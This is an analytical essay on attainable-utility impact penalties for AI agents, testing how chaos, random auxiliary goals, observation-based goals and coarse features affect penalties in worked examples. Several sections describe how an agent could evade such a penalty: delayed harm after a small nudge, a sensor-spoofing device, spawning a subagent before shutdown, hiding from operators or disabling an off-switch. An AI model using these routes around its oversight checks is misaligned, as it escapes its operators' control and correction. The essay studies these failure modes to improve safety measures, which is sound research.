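In Filan's test case Chaotic Hurricanes, a companion to Chaotic Weather, an agent again has to cool a data centre. Whatever it does will create some hurricanes and prevent others, with the total roughly unchanged. If it cools the building normally, the hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. It can also aim them at industrial nations, which would reduce greenhouse gas emissions and make the building easier to keep cool. The agent should choose normal cooling.

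Whether an attainable-utility penalty gives that result depends on whether aiming the storms changes any auxiliary Q-value. In an invented example, 10 hurricanes a season each hit a different one of 100 regions, 10 of which are industrial. The auxiliary set has one goal per region, worth 10 if the region escapes and 0 if a hurricane hits it. For now, we assume the agent can't intervene again after its first choice.

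An agent that can't forecast the season gives each region a 1 in 10 chance of being hit, so every goal is worth 9 if the agent does nothing. Normal cooling sends the hurricanes elsewhere, but the agent doesn't know where, so every goal is still worth 9 and the penalty is 0. If the agent aims all ten at the industrial regions, their goals fall from 9 to 0, for a total change of 90. The other 90 regions are now safe, so their goals rise from 9 to 10, which adds another 90. The penalty is 180, even though the number of hurricanes is the same.

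A perfect forecaster gets a different result. It knows which ten regions will suffer if it does nothing, and that normal cooling will shift the damage to ten others. Ten goals rise by 10 and ten fall by 10, so the penalty is 200. Aiming the hurricanes at the industrial regions also gives a penalty of 200 if those regions would otherwise have escaped.

| Model that computes the penalty | Normal cooling | Aimed hurricanes |
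|---|---|---|
| Cannot forecast any hurricane, even an aimed one | 0 | 0 |
| Can forecast only aimed hurricanes | 0 | 180 |
| Can forecast every hurricane | 200 | 200 |

Only the middle row gives the agent a reason to prefer normal cooling. It describes an agent that can hold storms to a course without knowing where they would have gone on their own, which isn't absurd. AI Impacts observes that people can't predict the weather far ahead but can partly control it, for example by seeding clouds, because they can adjust what they do every day. But an agent that aims storms as Hakim and Agrawal did, by computing their paths from a known starting point, would also know a good deal about where they would have gone on their own, so it would be closer to the bottom row.

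The choice of auxiliary goals can change every row. If the only auxiliary goal is that the agent stays switched on, or that the world has few hurricanes, aiming hurricanes may add nothing to the penalty. A goal that rewards total industrial output would give the two actions different penalties even if the agent forecasts perfectly, because normal cooling barely changes total output.

The assumption that the agent will intervene later keeps the penalty low for harmless actions, but it can do the same for harmful ones. Suppose that on Monday the agent nudges a hurricane towards a city, and that on Tuesday it could still turn the hurricane away. The Q-value for the city's goal assumes the best possible policy from Tuesday on, which would be to turn the hurricane away, so Monday's nudge hardly changes the Q-value. On Tuesday the agent does nothing, for which the penalty is always zero. The hurricane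 destroys the city on Wednesday, and the agent has incurred almost no penalty.

Naiff and Goel describe a comparison, called an inaction rollout, that closes the loophole. The agent predicts what happens if it acts once and then does nothing for several steps, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. If the rollout extends to Wednesday, the city is ruined in the first branch and intact in the second, so Monday's nudge incurs the full penalty. This works only if the rollout is long enough to include the landfall and the agent's model is good enough to forecast it.

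## Random auxiliary goals that depend on fine detail

The storm and hurricane examples used auxiliary goals that make sense to people, about hay and inhabited regions. Turner hoped designers would not have to choose such goals. In his original 2018 proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he suggested that for an advanced agent they could "toss in a random set of utility functions" and still get a sensible penalty.

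Krakovna's most serious concern, irrelevant factors, applies to random auxiliary goals. She expected most of the variation in such a goal's rewards to come from things like heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. Chaotic divergence would then affect the rewards of almost every auxiliary goal. The penalty would not stay low, because the rewards would depend on these details and the agent couldn't restore them.

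### How much a random goal depends on a vase

Suppose a room contains a vase, either whole or broken, and the room's air can be in any of 10,000 arrangements. That makes 20,000 microstates. A random goal assigns each microstate a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Two microstates that differ only in the air then differ in reward by 1/3 on average. The vase's effect is the difference between the average reward of the 10,000 microstates with a whole vase and that of the 10,000 with a broken one. Both averages are close to 0.5, and they typically differ by only about 0.003. So the air affects the reward about a hundred times as much as the vase does, and half of all goals drawn this way favour a broken vase. Real air has vastly more than 10,000 arrangements, which makes the imbalance far larger.

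Turner chose goals in a way close to this. On AXRP he said the auxiliary goals in his first experiments were reward functions generated uniformly at random over the states of the environment. But those environments were small grids that didn't simulate air. A state was little more than the positions of the agent and a few objects, and five random goals were enough.

### An exact forecast and no control

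We can use the same kind of goal to test what happens in a chaotic world. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the agent acts once, the world then settles into a final microstate, and each goal's value is the undiscounted reward it assigns to that microstate. The penalty is the absolute difference in value between acting and doing nothing, averaged over a large set of auxiliary goals.

Suppose first that the agent knows exactly which microstate will follow each action but can't influence anything after its first move. Each Q-value is then a single random reward. For two independent rewards x and y, both uniform between 0 and 1, the average difference is

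E|x − y| = 1/3

Every action that disturbs the air therefore has a penalty of 1/3. The agent gets the same penalty for stepping around the vase as for breaking it, and the same penalty for cooling a data centre normally as for starting an ice age. A state-difference penalty gave the same result, and adjusting the weight on the penalty doesn't help here either.

Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* includes a system that has to make bread from wheat. Grinding the wheat is irreversible, so designers must set the penalty's weight low enough to allow an irreversible action. With these random goals, a weight low enough to let the system grind the wheat would also let it do anything else that earned at least as much reward.

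Another problem is that random differences between penalties are larger when the auxiliary set is small. The penalties for two different actions typically differ by about 0.14 with five goals and about 0.03 with 100. Chance alone determines which action has the larger penalty, so an ice age is equally likely to get a smaller or a larger penalty than normal cooling.

### A forecast spread over many microstates

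No real agent can forecast single molecules. Suppose instead that the agent considers M microstates equally likely after each action, and that the microstates it expects after acting all differ from those it expects after doing nothing. Each Q-value is then an average of M random rewards.

Averaging brings the Q-values closer together. A single reward has a variance of 1/12, so an average of M has a variance of 1/(12M), and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 1/(6M). When M is large, this difference follows a bell curve, and its average size is about 0.8 times its standard deviation:

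E|difference| ≈ 0.8 × √(1/(6M)) ≈ 0.33/√M

At M = 10,000, the penalty for stirring the air falls to only about 0.003, but so does the penalty for the ice age. Designers could multiply the weight by a hundred to penalize the ice age heavily again, but they would then penalize normal cooling just as heavily.

The result is a little better if the forecasts for acting and doing nothing overlap. On Park's analysis of chaos, a butterfly's flap barely changes the probability of a distant tornado. If the same is true of normal cooling, the agent may eventually expect the same range of microstates whether it cools the building or does nothing, in which case the penalty for cooling falls to zero. An ice age leads to colder microstates that the forecast for doing nothing excludes, so its penalty stays at 0.003 and is now correctly higher than the penalty for cooling.

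This ordering is fragile, though. The penalty depends on the square root of the share of the forecast that doesn't overlap, so an action that shifts 1% of the forecast receives a tenth of the penalty for an ice age. With a realistic number of microstates, both penalties would be so close to zero that designers would need an enormous weight for either to affect the agent's behavior.

### Filan's dilemma

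In the 2019 discussion where Krakovna raised her objection, Filan argued that the distribution from which designers draw the goals amounts to a representation of the world. He thought that if this representation differs too much from the one people care about, the penalty will either rule out any realistic impact or fail to penalise harm. Turner asked whether Filan had a central example in mind, and Filan said no.

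The calculations above give an example of each failure. With an exact forecast, every action has a penalty of 1/3, so a weight high enough to prevent an ice age also prevents ordinary work. When the forecast is spread over 10,000 microstates, every penalty is small, including the one for causing an ice age. An agent could move from the second failure to the first as its forecasts improved, because the penalty for ordinary cooling would rise about a hundredfold as M fell from 10,000 to 1.

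Rohin Shah made a similar prediction about the attainable-utility penalty in general. He thought it would block most interesting plans, both useful and catastrophic, and that once designers adjusted it to allow useful plans, it would also allow catastrophic ones.

### Turner's reply

So far, the agent has had no control over what happens after its first move, but Turner's reply to worries about random goals is about control. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he theorized that what the auxiliary goals reward hardly matters for an advanced agent, because there is a "common utility achievement currency of power". An agent with more resources can do better at almost any goal, and a switched-off agent can't do well at any. He accepted that few random goals would have anything to do with human concerns, but suspected that the penalty would still capture shifts in power.

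To include power in the model, let the agent choose among k final microstates after its first move. For each auxiliary goal, the attainable utility is the highest of k random rewards. On average, k random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into k + 1 equal gaps, with one gap above the highest point, so

expected best of k = k/(k + 1)

An agent with 2 options can expect an attainable utility of 0.67, and one with 20 options can expect 0.95. An action that takes an agent from 2 options to 20 raises attainable utility by 0.29 for the average goal, even though each goal rewards different microstates and none rewards anything a person would recognise as valuable. This strongly supports Turner, because the penalty registers a gain in power without the designers having to know what the power is for.

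On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a speed boost, which would probably make an agent better at two quite different tasks. He wrote his next paper to explain formally why abilities should be linked in this way. His doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes that paper's proof that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and keeps it running.

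If power is useful for most goals, then gaining power should change most attainable utilities, so the penalty for gaining it should be large. Designers also need the penalty for harmless actions to be small. The usefulness of power doesn't guarantee this, because attainable utilities could also change a great deal for reasons unrelated to power.

Another theorem, from the 2018 proposal, has a similar limit. Turner argued there that an agent can't change how well it can pursue its own goal without also changing how well it can pursue at least one other. But a random sample of goals might not include one that is affected.

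Filan also asked Turner why the penalty should depend on the robot's abilities, since a broken vase is a loss to the person who can no longer put it on the table. Turner said this was largely because the robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He thought the robot's abilities and the person's were related as long as people could still correct the robot and the robot could still do the right thing afterwards, because this limits how far value for the true goal can fall. He acknowledged that the relation is loose. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

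### When chaos replaces every option

In the example of the 18 added options, the agent also kept its original 2. In a chaotic world, an agent that acts keeps none of its original options, because once an action has stirred the air, every microstate the agent can reach is different from the ones it could have reached by doing nothing. The agent has k options if it does nothing and a completely separate set of m options if it acts.

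The average penalty is easy to calculate. For any two numbers x and y, |x − y| equals twice the larger number minus both of them. The larger of the two best rewards is the best of all k + m options together, so

average penalty = 2(k + m)/(k + m + 1) − k/(k + 1) − m/(m + 1)

With one option in each set, this gives 1/3, as before. Some other values are:

| Options if the agent does nothing | Options if it acts | Average penalty |
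|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

Going from 2 options to 20 still incurs a penalty of 0.29, but a harmless action that swaps 2 options for 2 others incurs 0.27. Nearly all of the penalty for gaining power now comes from disturbing the air, as Krakovna's objection would suggest.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner mentions goals whose rewards change for arbitrary reasons, such as "weird" utility functions that jump from 0 to 1 when the agent observes one specific history. He expected these to penalise all actions equally, and the scaling of the penalty to smooth this out. In the 2018 version, the unit of impact is the penalty for a small reference action, such as using a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, so an agent's impact budget is a number of paperclips.

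In the model, however, dividing by this unit doesn't remove the part of the penalty that the actions share. If making a paperclip swaps 2 options for 2 others, the unit is 0.27, and the penalty for going from 2 options to 20 is only 1.1 units. An agent allowed a penalty of two units could still do this.

The designers could do better by averaging attainable utility over all the auxiliary goals for each action before they take the difference. That average is k/(k + 1) no matter which k microstates are available, so swapping 2 options for 2 others incurs no penalty, while going from 2 to 20 still incurs a penalty of 0.29. This amounts to penalising a change in power directly, which is how Turner later described an ideal version of his method.

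The drawback is that losses for some goals can cancel out gains for others. The agent could break the vase or start an ice age without penalty, as long as it had as many options afterwards as before. Turner might accept this for the vase. He conjectured that badly specified goals lead to catastrophe mainly because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If so, a penalty that prevented large gains in power would prevent most catastrophes, even if it didn't protect vases. But it wouldn't stop an agent that could start an ice age using only the power it already had.

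### An agent with very many options

In the lower rows of the table, the agent already has 1,000 options. If a harmless action replaces them with 1,000 others, the penalty is only about 0.001. With k options, it is about 1/k when k is large. This is recovery again, since both sets are large enough to contain a nearly perfect microstate for any goal. Chaos replaces every microstate, but the agent's ability to achieve the goal barely changes.

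Unfortunately, further gains in power also incur little penalty. Going from 1,000 options to 10,000 raises the expected best reward only from 0.9990 to 0.9999. When chaos replaces every option, the average penalty for this gain is 0.0009, slightly less than the 0.0010 for a harmless swap. This is because the best of 10,000 rewards is so close to 1 that its random variation adds very little to the difference between the two best rewards. The penalty would therefore slightly favour a tenfold gain in power over ordinary work.

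Losses of power are still expensive. Falling from 1,000 options to 100 costs nine times as much as a harmless swap.

The last row of the table best supports Turner. It covers an agent that hides from operators who are about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, the world takes a single course that the agent can't influence. If it hides, it can choose among 1,000 outcomes. The penalty for hiding is 0.50, about 500 times the penalty for an ordinary action by an agent that expects to stay on. Random goals work well in this case even though chaos replaces every microstate.

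*Towards a New Impact Measure* also considers an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. Such an agent can undo anything, so making a paperclip doesn't change what it can attain, and the unit of impact is zero. A special rule then penalizes every action except doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. Turner called this result trivial. For a less powerful agent, with a solar system's worth of computing material, he expected the budget to stay about the same because the agent would keep recalculating the unit.

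Recalculating the unit works well if the agent keeps most of its options. Suppose making a paperclip uses up 1 option out of 1,000. The unit is then about one millionth, and an action that adds 9,000 options is penalized as much as making about 900 paperclips. But if making a paperclip replaces all 1,000 options, the same gain in power is penalized only as much as making about 0.9 paperclips. Recalculation corrects for the small size of the numbers, but it can't distinguish a gain in power from a chaotic change in the agent's options.

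### Power over the weather but not over molecules

Even the agent with 2 options had the extraordinary ability to choose exactly which microstate would come about. A more realistic agent might be able to choose among several kinds of weather without controlling the molecules. Suppose each of its options leads to a probability distribution over 10,000 microstates, so that the value of each option is an average of 10,000 random rewards.

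An agent with no choice can then expect 0.500 from a random goal, an agent with 2 kinds of weather to choose from 0.502, and an agent with 20 kinds 0.505. The last agent is very powerful by any ordinary standard, but its power hardly helps with these goals because they reward arrangements of molecules that it can't bring about. If an action replaces all the options, the penalty is about 0.004 for going from 2 kinds of weather to 20 and about 0.003 for a harmless swap.

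Turner did say that his method would be less reliable for less intelligent agents, which probably wouldn't model how their abilities at different goals are connected. But he expected it to become fully robust sometime before an agent reached human level, whereas in this model power has little effect on attainable utility until the agent can steer molecules, which no person can do. (He had in mind goals defined on the agent's observations, to which this calculation doesn't directly apply.)

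### Goals that pay out at every step

The model also understates Turner's case because it counts each reward only once, at the end, whereas attainable utility normally adds up rewards over many steps. Chaotic differences partly cancel when summed over those steps, but a lasting gain in power does not.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, the maximum attainable utility is 100. If the agent has an exact forecast but no control, the attainable utilities of two futures with different air at every step differ by an average of about 2.3, or 2% of the maximum. When the goal gave a single reward, the average difference was 33% of the maximum.

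Now suppose the agent can choose its next microstate at every step, from a fresh set of options each time. With 20 options, it can collect about 95 points by always taking the best one. With 2 options, it can't expect more than about 82, however far ahead it plans. The gain in power therefore adds at least 13 points, while a harmless action that replaces all the microstates in the agent's future changes the total by less than 1 point on average. The penalty for gaining power is more than twenty times the penalty for a harmless action, compared with 1.1 times when the goal gave reward only once.

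This is the best case for Turner's reply in a chaotic world, but it requires the agent to plan far ahead and the gain in power to last. The penalty still doesn't protect the vase, because a random goal of this kind doesn't depend to any useful extent on whether the vase is whole. Nor does it discourage causing an ice age, if the agent has as many options at each step afterwards as it had before. With these goals and a long planning horizon, the penalty measures power fairly well but little else.

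### When similar states have similar rewards

All of these results assume that the reward of one microstate is independent of the rewards of similar microstates. Few goals that people care about work that way. For example, a dry field of hay is still dry after one molecule of air moves.

To build some similarity into the random goals, divide the microstates into two groups, one for the present climate and one for an ice age. Each group gets a random reward, and so does each microstate within it. The total reward is

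w × (group's reward) + (1 − w) × (microstate's own reward)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The goals are still random, and the designers haven't decided which climate is better. If the agent's forecast after each action covers 10,000 microstates in one group, with no overlap between forecasts, the average penalties are:

| Weight on the group's reward (w) | Normal cooling | Ice age |
|---|---|---|
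| 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Even with a weight of 0.1, the penalty for an ice age is about eleven times the penalty for normal cooling. Averaging over 10,000 microstates almost eliminates the part of the reward specific to each microstate but leaves the shared part unchanged.

This result depends on the agent's uncertainty about the exact microstate. If the agent can forecast it, a weight of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 0.30 for both actions. A weight of 0.5 gives 0.17 for normal cooling and 0.23 for an ice age, a much smaller improvement than in the table.

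Shared rewards also make ordinary kinds of power noticeably affect what an agent can expect from a random goal. Suppose there is a separate group for each kind of weather and w is 0.5. An agent that can choose among 2 kinds of weather can expect about 0.58 from a random goal, and one that can choose among 20 can expect about 0.73. The gain is 0.14, compared with 0.004 when every microstate had an unrelated reward. Turner's common currency now works for an agent that can't control molecules, as long as its power is over things that the groups distinguish.

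But the designers have to choose the groups. Grouping microstates by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the room is odd or even would also give many microstates the same reward, but it would be useless. So Filan was right that the distribution of goals amounts to a representation of the world, although it can be cruder than he feared. The designers have to specify, at least roughly, which states are alike, but not which are good.

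Turner's dissertation offers another way to narrow down the goals. It describes a game in which the agent doesn't know its objective until a person tells it later. Until then, it should maximise its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. A person would not plausibly ask for one particular arrangement of air molecules, so the agent could ignore a reward for it. This again requires a person or a learning process to decide what people might plausibly want.

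Physical similarity can't always replace that decision. On AXRP, Krakovna recalled an example by Stuart Armstrong in which a robot might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but the spill could matter a great deal if it is some special kind of water. A penalty based on goals that treat all water alike would be the same for both spills.

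## Whether the goals are defined over the world, observations or chosen features

Most of the auxiliary goals so far have assigned rewards to states of the world, so someone had to decide what counts as a state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that impact penalties may be very sensitive to this decision. Turner hoped to avoid the decision by defining the goals over what the agent observes.

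### Histories of actions and observations

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations, such as camera images. An auxiliary goal gives each sequence of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. To compute the penalty, the agent only needs a model that predicts its observations. Nobody has to list what the world contains or say how far apart two states are, so Turner described the measure as independent of any particular representation of the world.

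Defining goals over observations rather than world states makes no difference in a grid world where the agent observes the whole state, but it does in a real room. When Krakovna objected that random goals would mostly reward arrangements of air molecules, Turner replied that his real-world version of the penalty does not reward states, and that different arrangements of molecules would not by themselves change the agent's behaviour.

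If the goals are defined over observations, a difference that never reaches a sensor doesn't affect the penalty. But chaotic differences grow, and eventually they change what the sensors record, such as which day it rains or who walks past the camera.

A goal can also score the agent's own actions. Chaos in the air hardly affects how well the agent can achieve such a goal, because an agent that is switched on can still choose any action. For the same reason, the goal adds nothing to the penalty for breaking a vase.

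### Looking away from a yellow wall

Turner's example of the yellow wall used goals over observations, with random weights on the pixels of the camera image. Suppose that for one of these goals, added up over time, the agent is facing a white wall, a view worth 0.6 per step, and after one step it could be facing a window, a view worth 0.8 per step. Painting the wall yellow would lower the wall's score to 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the agent can attain:

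- with the wall white: 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8
- with the wall yellow: 0.3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5

The penalty for painting is only 0.3 because the agent turns to the window in both cases. If the camera were bolted in place, the two values would be 6 and 3, and the penalty would be ten times as large.

The agent can look away from damage as easily as from harmless paint, so the penalty stays low for any harm that leaves it something equally good to look at. If it wrecks the room behind the wall, the window is still worth 0.8 per step, and this goal adds almost nothing to the penalty. Even an ice age that turned the view from the window white would add little if some indoor view scored nearly as well.

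### Whether better sensors bring the detail back

How much the fine detail in a camera image affects the penalty depends on how the goal turns images into rewards. For example, a goal might multiply the brightness of each pixel in a million-pixel image by a random weight between 0 and 1, then average the results. If moving air makes every pixel brighter or darker at random by 0.1, the changes nearly cancel, and the reward typically moves by about 0.00006. If paint darkens a tenth of the image by 0.1, the changes all have the same sign, and the reward falls by 0.005, more than eighty times as much.

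This works because the weights are all positive. With weights between −1 and 1, the effects of the paint mostly cancel too, typically leaving a total of about 0.00002, which is less than the effect of the flicker.

A goal could also assign an unrelated random reward to every possible image. A single changed pixel would then matter as much as a broken vase, and the goal would have the same problem as a random goal over microstates. Turner's 2018 version includes every utility function a computer could calculate, but gives less weight to those that take longer to describe. This practically excludes a table listing a separate reward for each image, but not a short program that scrambles each image into a random-looking number.

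(In their SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues avoided random rewards over whole images, which would have taken far too much experience to learn, and mostly used the output of a learned image encoder.)

Designers could also give the agent coarser senses. Krakovna observed that an agent unable to perceive air molecules would treat all their arrangements as the same, much as people do. But she noted that some things that matter to people, such as poisonous gas in a room, are also hard to perceive. An agent with only a camera might release the gas without changing any of its predicted images until the gas made someone collapse. A gas detector would solve this problem, but one sensitive enough to find traces of poison would also record how chaotic air currents carry them around the room. Krakovna concluded that designers may not want to limit the agent's perception to the human level.

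### When the agent controls what it observes

An agent can satisfy a goal over observations by wireheading, which means changing what reaches its sensors without achieving anything else in the world. Turner lists a version of this among the tactics people had found for evading his penalty. The agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and displays images that keep the attainable utility of each auxiliary goal unchanged. The agent could then start an ice age without any goal defined over camera images adding to the penalty. An ordinary screen would be less useful, because being able to display the perfect image for every goal would raise the agent's attainable utilities, and the penalty counts gains.

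Turner's remedy was an extra penalty for any action that doesn't make the agent's primary goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Building the device doesn't help cool a data centre, so the agent would be penalised for building it. The remedy only works if designers divide the agent's behaviour into small enough actions. Otherwise, the agent could avoid the penalty by building the device as part of an action that also does useful work.

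The remedy also doesn't help if the agent already has a screen it can put in front of its camera. That agent can get close to the maximum score for any camera goal in almost any future, as long as it keeps running and the screen works. The whole auxiliary set then behaves much like a single goal of staying switched on, so chaos has little effect on the penalty, but so does most harm.

### A single goal of staying switched on

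Turner suggested an auxiliary set with only one goal, which gives a reward of 1 while the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. He regarded it as a direct measure of power. Krakovna agreed that her worry about air molecules doesn't apply to this goal, because it isn't random.

In the data centre case, the result for this goal depends on how an ice age would affect the off-switch. Suppose the goal is worth 1 if the agent is still on at the end of the year, and the agent expects a 90% chance of this whether it cools the building normally or does nothing. Assume for now that the agent can't influence the outcome later.

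| What the ice age does | Chance that the agent is still on | Penalty for the ice age |
|---|---|---|
| Leads the operators to switch the agent off | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Stops the operators from reaching the switch | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Affects neither the operators nor the power supply | 0.9 | 0 |

Normal cooling has a penalty of 0 in every row. In the first row, the operators' disapproval indirectly makes the penalty depend on human values. Turner hoped for this effect, but added that the agent might still do small bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. The 0.8 would also shrink if the agent could later hide from its operators, because attainable utility assumes the best available policy for staying on, and the agent would then expect to remain on after the ice age.

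Chaos can affect this goal through the operators. A change in the weather might determine who is on duty and whether that person presses the button. Turner acknowledged that most actions probably change the chance of shutdown at least slightly.

The survival goal works much better for shutdown itself. In an example from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent believes there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. If it disables the switch, its chance of staying on rises from 0.05 to 1, so the penalty is 0.95. Turner used three goals about the agent's position on a grid, but the survival goal alone gives the same number. With his unit of impact set at 0.5 and a budget of one unit, the scaled penalty is 1.9. The agent can gain at most 1 from its task, so it leaves the switch alone.

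This result can fail because of timing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the attainable utility of survival barely depends on the first action. They calculate a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch on the first step. An inaction rollout that continues past shutdown would instead compare an agent that stays on with one that has been shut down. That penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

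The survival goal leaves another gap because it applies to one particular agent. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can bypass a penalty on gaining power by creating a subagent, as long as it doesn't control what the subagent does. For example, an agent about to be switched off could start a second agent with the same task and then accept the shutdown. The first agent survives no longer than it would have otherwise, so the penalty is zero. Turner claimed in 2018 that creating a powerful successor would count as about as much impact as becoming one. That claim fails for this auxiliary set, though it may hold for some others.

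Designers could instead reward a working off-switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an example of an auxiliary goal whose value is 1 if the shutdown button works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent averages this value over its beliefs about the state of the world, so the button doesn't have to be in view of a camera. Disabling the button lowers the average, which the penalty counts as impact, but an ice age that leaves the button working adds nothing to the penalty.

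Turner's other suggestion for a single goal was the agent's own task. If the task is to cool a data centre, an ice age makes the task easier to achieve, and the penalty counts that gain. But if the agent could already have kept the data centre cool on 95% of days, the ice age can raise attainable utility by only 5% of the maximum. The better the agent already is at its task, the less this goal penalises making the task easier.

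### From microstates to features

Krakovna tried to work out when the choice of representation would stop mattering. She described a chain in which each level is a function of the one before:

1. microstates, such as the exact configuration of every quark
2. observations, such as pixels
3. coarse-grained states, each of which groups many observations together
4. features, such as the colour of a vase and whether it is whole

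She called a representation compatible with the true reward function if it never puts two microstates with different true rewards in the same state. Without this condition, designers could put every microstate in one state, and the penalty would always be zero. She then asked whether a penalty would stay the same under every compatible representation.

Suppose people care whether a vase is whole but not whether it is green or blue. The coarsest description that captures this has two states, "whole" and "broken". A goal defined over these two states gives green and blue vases the same reward, even if designers later add colour to the description. Painting the vase therefore incurs no penalty under either description.

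Suppose designers start with the finer description and draw the goals at random. "Whole and green", "whole and blue" and "broken" each get an independent reward between 0 and 1. If the agent can't change anything afterwards, painting the vase and breaking it each change the reward by 1/3 on average.

Krakovna concluded that an attainable-utility penalty is independent of representation only if designers define it over the coarsest representation compatible with the true reward. She thought the same was true of relative reachability if designers measured access to sets of states as well as single states. For example, the set of all states with a whole vase stays the same when the description also includes colour.

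This condition is very demanding. If it is taken literally, the coarsest compatible representation puts two microstates in the same state exactly when they have the same true reward. To construct it, designers would have to know, for any two possible worlds, whether people should value them equally. They would then know nearly all of the true reward function, except which values are higher.

Independence of representation doesn't answer the butterfly-effect objection. When Filan raised the objection in 2019, Turner asked how it fitted with his own claim that the measure was independent of representation. Another participant replied that this independence made no difference, because any reasonable representation would still register which people are born.

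The coarsest compatible representation might treat two worlds with different people as the same, but only if the worlds are equally good, which designers can't determine without a value judgement. People's more ordinary descriptions distinguish the two worlds, so the chaotic difference remains.

Designers could define the goals using a cruder description. A goal that rewards the number of healthy people in a town doesn't depend on which children are born there, as long as the number stays about the same. But it also gives the same reward if an agent replaces the present inhabitants with equally many healthy strangers. A better set of goals might refer to living people individually and to future people only by number, but the designers would have to choose that distinction too.

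### Coarse features that still register chaos

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examined whether coarser features would solve the problem. They agreed that an agent doesn't need irrelevant detail. An agent that forecasts demand for an online shop, for example, doesn't have to model every customer separately. But they pointed out that coarse features don't make the world less chaotic, and that chaos still affects some of them, such as the weather. An advanced agent might also change its own features to predict better, and the designers would then no longer control how coarse they are.

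The first difficulty is less serious for an attainable-utility penalty than for a state-difference penalty, because an agent can often recover from a change in the weather. The second applies to goals written in terms of the features that the agent replaces. Designers could avoid it by keeping a fixed copy of the old features for computing the penalty, but the copy would still omit everything the old features omitted.

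Naiff and Goel describe a different problem with choosing features only because they are large. In their example, an AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth, which over a billion years displaces the planets in their orbits. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth has a trivial impact in comparison. They conclude that designers have to specify what matters to people.

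An attainable-utility penalty avoids the problem in this example if it uses discounting. At a discount of 1% a year, a change ten thousand years away adds almost nothing to the penalty. But discounting doesn't help with large changes that happen soon. If the auxiliary set contained a goal for the position of every sand dune in a desert and one goal for the health of a nearby village, a change in the wind could cause a larger penalty than an epidemic.

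### Goals taken from earlier tasks

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues suggest a way to obtain relevant goals without listing side effects. Designers train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment, and the agent learns a Q-function for each task. The designers then give it a more ambitious task and use the old Q-functions to compute the penalty.

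The agent would receive a penalty for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, in proportion to how much each action affected the earlier tasks. Designers wouldn't have to anticipate every way of breaking a machine, because anything that made widgets harder to produce would lower the widget Q-value. Turner and colleagues present this as speculation about environments that the agent can observe only partly, and they did not test it in that paper.

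Goals like these would exclude most chaotic detail. The positions of individual molecules don't affect whether a floor is clean, and an agent that has only worked indoors probably hasn't learned any connection between distant weather and widgets. But it may not have learned how an ice age would affect widgets either. Its Q-function would then have to assign a value to a situation unlike anything in its training, and that value might not be low. The three tasks also leave out harms that don't affect them, such as solvent fumes drifting from the factory into a neighbouring school.

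Turner has since added a warning to the 2018 essay on his own website. He now considers it a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, because during training a reward works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the agent. This criticism doesn't affect the definition of the penalty, which uses the auxiliary rewards only to measure what the agent could achieve. But designers can't assume that an agent trained with the penalty will want to keep its impact low in new situations.

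### Whether choosing the goals is as hard as learning human values

If designers have to choose features, they face Filan's objection that they might as well drop the penalty and teach the agent what people want (value learning).

Krakovna replied that a penalty only has to be easier to design than a full solution to value learning. She suggested an auxiliary set that rewards a broad sample of the things people care about and relies on generalisation to cover the rest. Choosing the sample might not be easy, but she thought it unlikely to be as hard as learning human values in general.

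One reason to agree is that designers don't have to know which outcomes are good. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives another example, in which an agent is next to a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. The auxiliary set contains four goals: the floor being painted, the floor being unpainted, the agent being in the closet and the agent being outside it. Choosing these goals doesn't require deciding whether the floor looks better painted. Painting the floor makes one goal unattainable, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet makes two unattainable, because the agent can then neither leave nor paint, so the penalty is 1/2.

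How much work this saves depends on how complicated human values are. With 20 yes-or-no features, designers would need 40 goals of this kind, two for each feature. The features can occur in about a million combinations, and if a full account of human values had to rank all of them, Krakovna's method would be far easier. But if the value of a combination is just the sum of the values of its features, a full account needs only 20 numbers, and finding the right features would be most of the work, as Filan suspected.

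Krakovna also pointed to a method that Rohin Shah and his colleagues published in 2019, which learns what is effectively an impact measure without asking anyone anything. The agent examines the state of its environment when it starts. If a room is full of intact vases, the people there must have taken care to avoid them, so the agent should too. But Turner and colleagues note that this method assumes the correct reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. The agent can infer the weights from the room, but it must still be given the features.

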